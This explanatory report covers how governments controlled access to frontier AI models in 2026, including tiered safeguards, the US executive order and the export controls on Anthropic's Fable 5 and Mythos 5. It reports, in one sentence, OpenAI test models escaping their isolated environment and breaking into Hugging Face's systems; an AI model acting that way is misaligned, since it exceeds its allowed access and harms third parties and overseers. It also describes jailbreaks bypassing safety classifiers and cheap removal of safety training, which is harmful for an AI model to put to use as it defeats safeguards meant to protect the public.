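# Government control over access to the most capable AI models

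## What it means to control access to an AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and other data. Once trained, it can write, answer questions, produce software or carry out long tasks for a user. Training produces a set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who holds them can run a copy of the model. Controlling access to a model means deciding who may hold the weights, who may only send requests to a machine that holds them, and on what terms.

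Developers used to decide mostly by themselves who could use their models. In 2026 governments began to set conditions on access to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These conditions most affect the top tier, meaning the most capable models or versions when they are offered on stricter terms than the rest. A top-tier customer may need a licence, a vetted identity or a completed safety review, and can lose access later. Conditional availability means supply on these terms.

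### How a model reaches its users

The most direct way to get access to a model is to download it. This is possible when the developer publishes the model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone may copy, run and modify. But the processors alone for running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Because of such costs, many users of open-weight models use rented or shared servers.

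The weights of most frontier models stay with their developers. Customers use these models through an app, a website or an API. With API access, the customer's program sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the provider's servers, and only the answer comes back. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further for a particular task, without handing over the weights. Cloud companies resell access too, and OpenAI, for instance, offers security versions of its models through Amazon's Bedrock service as well as directly. Other people use a model only inside a finished product, such as a code scanner, and may not know which model is running. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the main options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open and described a trade-off along it, in which more closed releases limit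 risk but concentrate power.

In a hypothetical case, a US company trains a frontier model called Heron and sells API access to it. A small firm in Toronto uses Heron to build a product that looks for security flaws in hospital software. The Toronto firm is a downstream developer because it wrote the product but relies on Heron, which runs on someone else's servers, to read the code. Heron's developer can slow the firm's requests, block its account, change the model without notice, or retire the version the firm tested its product on. In a real case, OpenAI has told customers of one specialised security model that it will remove the model from its API on 1 February 2027 and that they should move to another.

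Providers cannot change or withdraw model weights that users have already downloaded. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts this among the benefits of open-weight models because it gives users a dependable base. The same property makes access difficult to control.

### The points of control

Governments can intervene earliest at training compute, the large quantity of specialised chips needed to make a frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that chips are physical goods that officials can identify, count and track, and that their supply chain has a few narrow bottlenecks. Governments can control access to compute through their power over chip sales and data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that they could let a company accumulate advanced chips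 only if it submits to oversight, and that regulators might in time approve individual training runs in advance. A government that refuses a run can allow it later, but revoking permission achieves little once copies of the model are circulating, because many people can then run it on hardware that nobody controls centrally. Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that the link between the two shifts as training methods grow more efficient, and Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements would make the scheme much less worthwhile.

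A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Websites that host downloads can remove a model, which deters casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. Theft would give the thief much the same access as publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

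As long as the weights stay on a server, whoever operates the server controls the running model. Toh and Jain list what the operator can do: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. All of this is reversible, which makes access to the running model the most flexible of the controls. A government normally cannot take these steps itself and has to order the operator to take them. Blocking an account, however, does not recover the answers the model has already given. A rival can collect answers in bulk and train a competing model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, reports large-scale attempts of this kind.

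A finer form of control blocks particular capabilities without cutting off the customer. When Anthropic launched a model called Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. The operator can loosen or tighten them for each customer.

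This control is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Outsiders paid by Anthropic to look for a universal jailbreak had found none after more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Attacks are far easier when a model's weights are open. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Developers that intend to publish a model's weights can protect it more durably by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Tse and colleagues caution that someone can still supply the missing information when using the model.

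Operators can restrict outputs as well as requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the company's strongest model in the background and give the user only a finished item, such as a suggested patch. Users can't type requests to the model, so they can't ask it for an attack.

The last point of control is the customer. Customer verification, also known by the banking term know-your-customer checks, covers who a user is, where they are and what they intend to do. The seller usually runs the checks, though a government can dictate whom the seller must refuse. For its most restricted security model, OpenAI requires a separate approval, a verified security set-up and requests from pre-registered internet addresses. The approved organisation's administrators then choose which staff and projects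 get the model. Revoking a customer's access is simple, but verifying the customer is harder. Solaiman and colleagues note that verification varies in reliability and raises privacy problems.

### One model, several tiers

Because the safeguards are separate from the weights, a developer can sell the same weights with different safeguards, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. Customers had to be vetted to use Mythos, but it cost the same as Fable, at $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $50 per million of output.

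The versions differ only where the safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the successors to the original models. The gap is far larger on offensive cyber tasks, because the classifiers stopped the original Fable 5 from making any progress in Anthropic's tests. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers.

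OpenAI grades its customers in a similar way, under a programme called Daybreak. The public and organisations at the first level, Daybreak Blue, get the GPT-6.2 Astra model with standard safeguards. Organisations at the stricter level, Daybreak Red, can switch on a mode in which the model refuses fewer security requests. Only they can use some of OpenAI's specialised cyber models.

So the top tier may be a mode of a model that millions of people already use, rather than a separate model. In that case, classifiers and refusals are what separate the tiers, and a reliable jailbreak would give an ordinary customer some of what a vetted customer has. Anyone who wants to restrict Mythos therefore needs to judge how well Fable's safeguards work.

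### The forms a condition can take

Under prior approval, nobody may supply a model until an authority agrees. Belfield describes a "release gate" at which regulators review independent tests, then authorise the release, ask for more tests or demand stronger safeguards. Suppose Heron's developer finishes training in March and files its results. The regulator demands a stricter filter on biology questions, so Heron doesn't go on sale until July. If the regulator had never replied, the developer could not have released Heron at all.

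Under delayed release, the developer instead waits a set period and may then release the model unless the government objects. The US executive order of June 2026 on frontier models, published in the Federal Register, tells officials to design a voluntary scheme of this kind. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which are organisations that may use a top-tier model before, or instead of, the general public. Developers can also stage a release on their own initiative. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the open-weight framework with the research organisation Concordia AI, gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then opened API access and finally published the weights. On a staged timetable, government testers might get Heron on 1 March, trusted partners on 31 March, and everyone else, including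 the Toronto firm, on 1 May.

A list of approved customers has no such end date. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, reserves the strictest form, "deny by default", for the most dangerous capabilities. Only a few well-vetted defenders would get access. Heron might then go to forty banks, hospitals and grid operators, while the Toronto firm would have to apply. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees them a place in Daybreak. Whoever draws up the list gains considerable influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes this point about the developers, which now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

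Excluding users by nationality is hard. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", and the company shut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes the total shutdown to the difficulty of sorting users by nationality. Under the same rule, the Toronto firm's Canadian engineers would lose access to Heron, as would an Indian engineer at a hospital in Ohio, but an American working in Berlin would keep it. Heron's developer could not determine these users' nationalities from their billing or internet addresses.

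Rules on permitted use restrict what a model may be used for, rather than who may use it. Daybreak customers may do defensive work on systems that they own or have authority to test. They may not resell the access or build it into anything their own customers use. Under those terms, the Toronto firm could use Heron to check its own servers but not put it in the product it sells. For a downstream developer, that is close to being refused access. Enforcement depends on how the model is supplied. A host can review what customers do, and Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default for this purpose. If customers download the weights, the developer can rely only on the licence to enforce its terms.

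Recall withdraws a model that people already use. Say a researcher finds a jailbreak, and the government orders Heron off the market. The developer switches off the API, and the Toronto firm's product either switches to an older model or stops working. If the developer had already published Heron's weights, the same order could end downloads from the official site, but the firm's copy and all others already downloaded would keep running.

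### Who should set the terms

Anyone can buy or download ordinary software on the seller's terms, and the seller usually doesn't ask anyone for permission to offer it. The question is whether the most capable AI models should be available in the same way and, if not, who should set the terms.

There are five main positions on how access to the most capable AI models should be decided. Supporters of executive control want the president and the security agencies to decide under existing national-security powers, such as export control law, which requires permission before listed goods, software or technology are transferred to foreign countries or persons. Supporters of statutory licensing want a legislature to set the standard and the procedure, and a regulator to apply them. A third group would leave the decision to developers, arguing that they know their models best and already run the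 checks. Advocates of open availability want the most capable models published or sold to anyone, because they consider concentrated control the greater danger. A fifth group, taking the point of view of countries that buy frontier models but do not make them, wants the supplier's government to guarantee its allies access, whatever it decides for others.

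## How the United States restricted top models in 2026

Before June 2026, the US government had never limited the release of a frontier model. Federal testers had early access to some models, but only with the developers' agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results.

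### Mythos Preview and its customer list

In early April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. It could find unknown flaws in software, including code that security experts had studied for decades, and combine them into a complete attack by itself. Anthropic supplied it only through Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. The Engadget article *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* lists Apple and NVIDIA among the partners and credits Glasswing with prompting the White House to rethink its AI policy. Some later accounts, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), mistakenly call the April model Mythos 5, which is the name of its June successor.

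Glasswing began with 12 US technology and financial firms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction based on interviews with people on several sides, describes how the group grew. Anthropic first added about 40 US software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too, so Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, which it approved. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more.

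One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other news outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the growing list damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release. The government was therefore already approving and removing names on Anthropic's customer list before it had announced a procedure for this.

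A contract dispute had also damaged relations between Anthropic and the administration. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

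### Executive Order 14409

The White House was by then planning a more general policy. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their ideas in the week of 27 April, and some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An earlier draft went further and proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, The Next Web reported in *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. President Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because of concerns that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien of the Associated Press.

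Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its central term, "covered frontier model", means a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws passes a set threshold. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring that ability and to set the threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model dangerous solely for its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

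Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development counted as covered. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security rules, and help officials choose the trusted partners that would get the model early.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", though many news reports describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no period between the release to those partners and the public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

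Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and the order elsewhere leaves intact the authority agencies already have by law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers.

Other parts of the order are meant to widen access. Officials must help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital or bank cannot use it to demand trusted-partner status.

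The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary design could fail if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that attackers could target the sensitive information the government would accumulate about models.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards strong enough for a public version. By Anthropic's account, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped to probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

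Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

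On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a national security threat. Herrera and Nolan say the 90-minute deadline came before the formal letter, while HSF Kramer describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the directive.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for not complying. The wording was this broad because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner in Ohio, the rule counts this as sending it to the country the foreigner comes from. HSF Kramer likens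 the action, whose legality is disputed, to the Commerce Department's "is-informed" letters, which immediately impose a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking.

Anthropic took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality.

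### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be the administration's AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He denied any connection with the Pentagon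 quarrel. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's response to the concerns.

Anthropic first gave its account on the evening of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, already known software flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

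Both sides accept that the researchers got past a safeguard and that Anthropic did not withdraw the models until the letter arrived. They dispute how serious the bypass was. Sacks reasoned that the safeguards made it acceptable to sell a version of Mythos to the public, so any bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. Anthropic compared what the bypass gave a user with what the same user could get elsewhere.

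Anthropic's argument also depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets requests in that margin, and perhaps slightly beyond it, past the classifiers, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic rated every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor and wrote that nobody had found a universal one.

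In the Amazon report, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, so if its results are right, customers could still use them to do what had led the government to take Fable off the market.

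Both accounts should be treated with caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong commercial interest in the result. Its comparisons cover only the cases in Amazon's report and can't rule out that the same method would have produced something worse on other software. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only the identification of flaws, and it mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June account. Sacks presented his version as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is at least partly second-hand. The most useful outside judgement would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, the department that issued the letter. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

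A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion would fit the letter's scope, as would the Post's report that the NSA wanted export controls before Fable came out. But both reports rely on unnamed sources, and Sacks mentioned only the jailbreak.

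### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knows how to build such safeguards. By 18 June, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the two sides were discussing a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

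The safeguard Anthropic eventually delivered was far from perfect. Its new classifier blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government accepted this in two steps. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter, it allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) described this as a new level of government influence over which companies could use AI models. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

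The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, to a small group of government-approved organisations. The government also remained involved in the Mythos customer list after the export controls. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners, in the United States and abroad.

At the same time, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for the tests and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with,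 how much effort they take to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's figures, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was missing from the initial group and took this as a possible sign of distrust between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

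While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, the day the government partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations.

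OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It accepted the limit as the fastest route to a general release within weeks.

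OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with officials, which made the government's role sound modest. But according to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Approving each customer gives the government a veto it would not have if OpenAI only told it who the customers were. OpenAI was not under a legal order like Anthropic's, but it had just seen the government impose that order on a competitor. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of a nominally voluntary review.

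The restriction also covered the less capable versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI first released all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, only to the approved partners, including Luna, which it designed to be fast and cheap. Even Sol, the most capable of the three, fell below the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's own risk rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

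The government cleared GPT-5.6 for wider release in July. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The unpublished framework

The framework required by the June order was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete but would not describe its contents, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself, so observers had expected to read it. The official responded that "unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

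Officials presented the text to selected companies on 4 August. According to Semafor, they told the companies that the framework would stay private, and also that a public event to promote it would follow later that month. What outsiders know of the terms comes mainly from people at the White House meetings who spoke to the press. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the fullest description:

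- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework, which explicitly does not restrict them once they are released.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees' access is limited, and detailed logs record who uses it.
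- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to change the model if reviewers find a problem.

The framework's reported definition of a covered model differs from the order's. The order covers any model that crosses a cyber threshold, whether its weights are open or closed. The framework covers only closed models and refers to national security risks in general. The exemption for open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported for the Daily Signal that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

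Secrecy also affects how well a voluntary scheme can work. Semafor reported that companies worried developers who had not been briefed would stay out because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Even the companies at the meeting may not have the full text. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that they were not allowed to scan or photograph the document, and that some were relying on memory. Five weeks after the meeting, Axios' sources still didn't know how a developer should approach the government, who would review the models, or exactly which models were covered.

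The same sources said the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by a model before its release. This had become a practical concern in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pre-release access might help officials find such a danger, but the reported terms would not require anyone to tell the public.

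The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported that month, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published. Stan argued that the secrecy favours large developers, which have seen the rules, over open-source developers, who were mostly left out of the preview.

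The order lets the government and developers choose the trusted partners together but sets no criteria for membership, so a company that wants early access to a frontier model has no published standard to meet. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place in the programme as one of the most sought-after in corporate America and reported widespread confusion about it.

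### Releases since September

Despite these gaps, the next frontier models reached the public without another shutdown. On 1 September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed the launch for more safety testing. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "in the coming days", according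 to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the US government's pre-release review when the company launched Astra. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that this review is voluntary and that the government expressly disclaims any power of preclearance. OpenAI's safety overview covers the company's own tests and safeguards but does not mention a government review.

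Astra got much easier terms than GPT-5.6, although OpenAI rated it more dangerous. In June the government had limited even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model to about 20 approved customers. In September OpenAI could plan to sell Astra, a Critical model, to the public within days of its first release. This may be partly because Astra was better protected, as OpenAI reports that it is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. It may also have helped that the government had completed its framework by then and no longer had to improvise. Customers could not have predicted how widely a model would be available from its capabilities alone.

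The strongest public models of December 2026 are also on general sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists it as available to subscribers on several paid plans, to developers through the API, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public but limits the less restricted mode to Daybreak Red organisations.

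## The case for executive control under national-security law

Supporters of executive control can point first to speed. In June 2026 Amazon's warning reached the administration on a Thursday, and users lost access to Fable 5 the following night. Congress is much slower. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services, dates from April 2025, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported. It was still pending in the Senate at the end of June, by which time Anthropic had released two generations of Mythos.

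Officials arguably had more time than this suggests. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the 9 June launch and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But the jailbreak was new, and Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. A review before launch can't deal with a flaw that outsiders find afterwards, so someone needs the power to act within hours.

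The second argument is that some of the evidence is secret. Officials may know from intelligence which foreign services are trying to use a model, and publishing that could expose the source. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the June decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. An official had earlier told reporters that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Both statements can be true if the claim prompted the evaluation, but the government would then have had only about a day to carry it out.

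Nobody outside the government can check whether the order was justified. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But she could judge only the report, and officials may well have had secret evidence that justified the order.

The third argument is that a dangerous release is hard to undo. A foreign intelligence service could use the model to find an unknown flaw in American software and keep exploiting it long after the model went offline. The official who described the order to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within weeks. If the order was a mistake, Anthropic and its customers lost only some weeks of business. This argument is strongest for published weights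 and weaker for a model on Anthropic's servers, which the company can switch off at any time.

Officials also presented the order as narrow. One told Axios that no other model was a national-security threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration in future. An order to one company avoids imposing a general licensing system on the rest of the industry. Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules for everyone.

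### What counts as an export

In June the government used its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company needs a licence only if the regulations cover the item, what it does with the item counts as an export, and a rule or letter requires a licence for that export.

The Export Administration Regulations cover commodities, software and technology. Technology here means know-how. Congress defined it as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, although the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary", as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The plans for a radar are technology, and so is an email that explains how to build one. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists items that need a licence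 for certain destinations, but it can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it sees a particular risk.

BIS's regulation *Export* (2016) defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The deemed export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A US company can therefore let a foreign engineer in Ohio run a program without making a deemed export.

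The Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016) says a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. "Foreign person" is narrower than "foreign national", the phrase Anthropic used in public. BIS's *Deemed Exports* says the rule exempts permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. An Indian engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable under the June letter, while a colleague on a temporary visa could not. This made it harder for Anthropic to sort users, because a passport alone would not have shown who was allowed access.

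A licence requirement normally depends on the item and its destination, but Commerce can also impose one directly by sending a company an is-informed letter. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip and chip-equipment makers about particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce reviews licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said it doesn't need their formal sign-off to send an is-informed letter.

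### The two grounds for the June letter

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter required a licence for supply "to any destination worldwide", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited one regulation and one statute.

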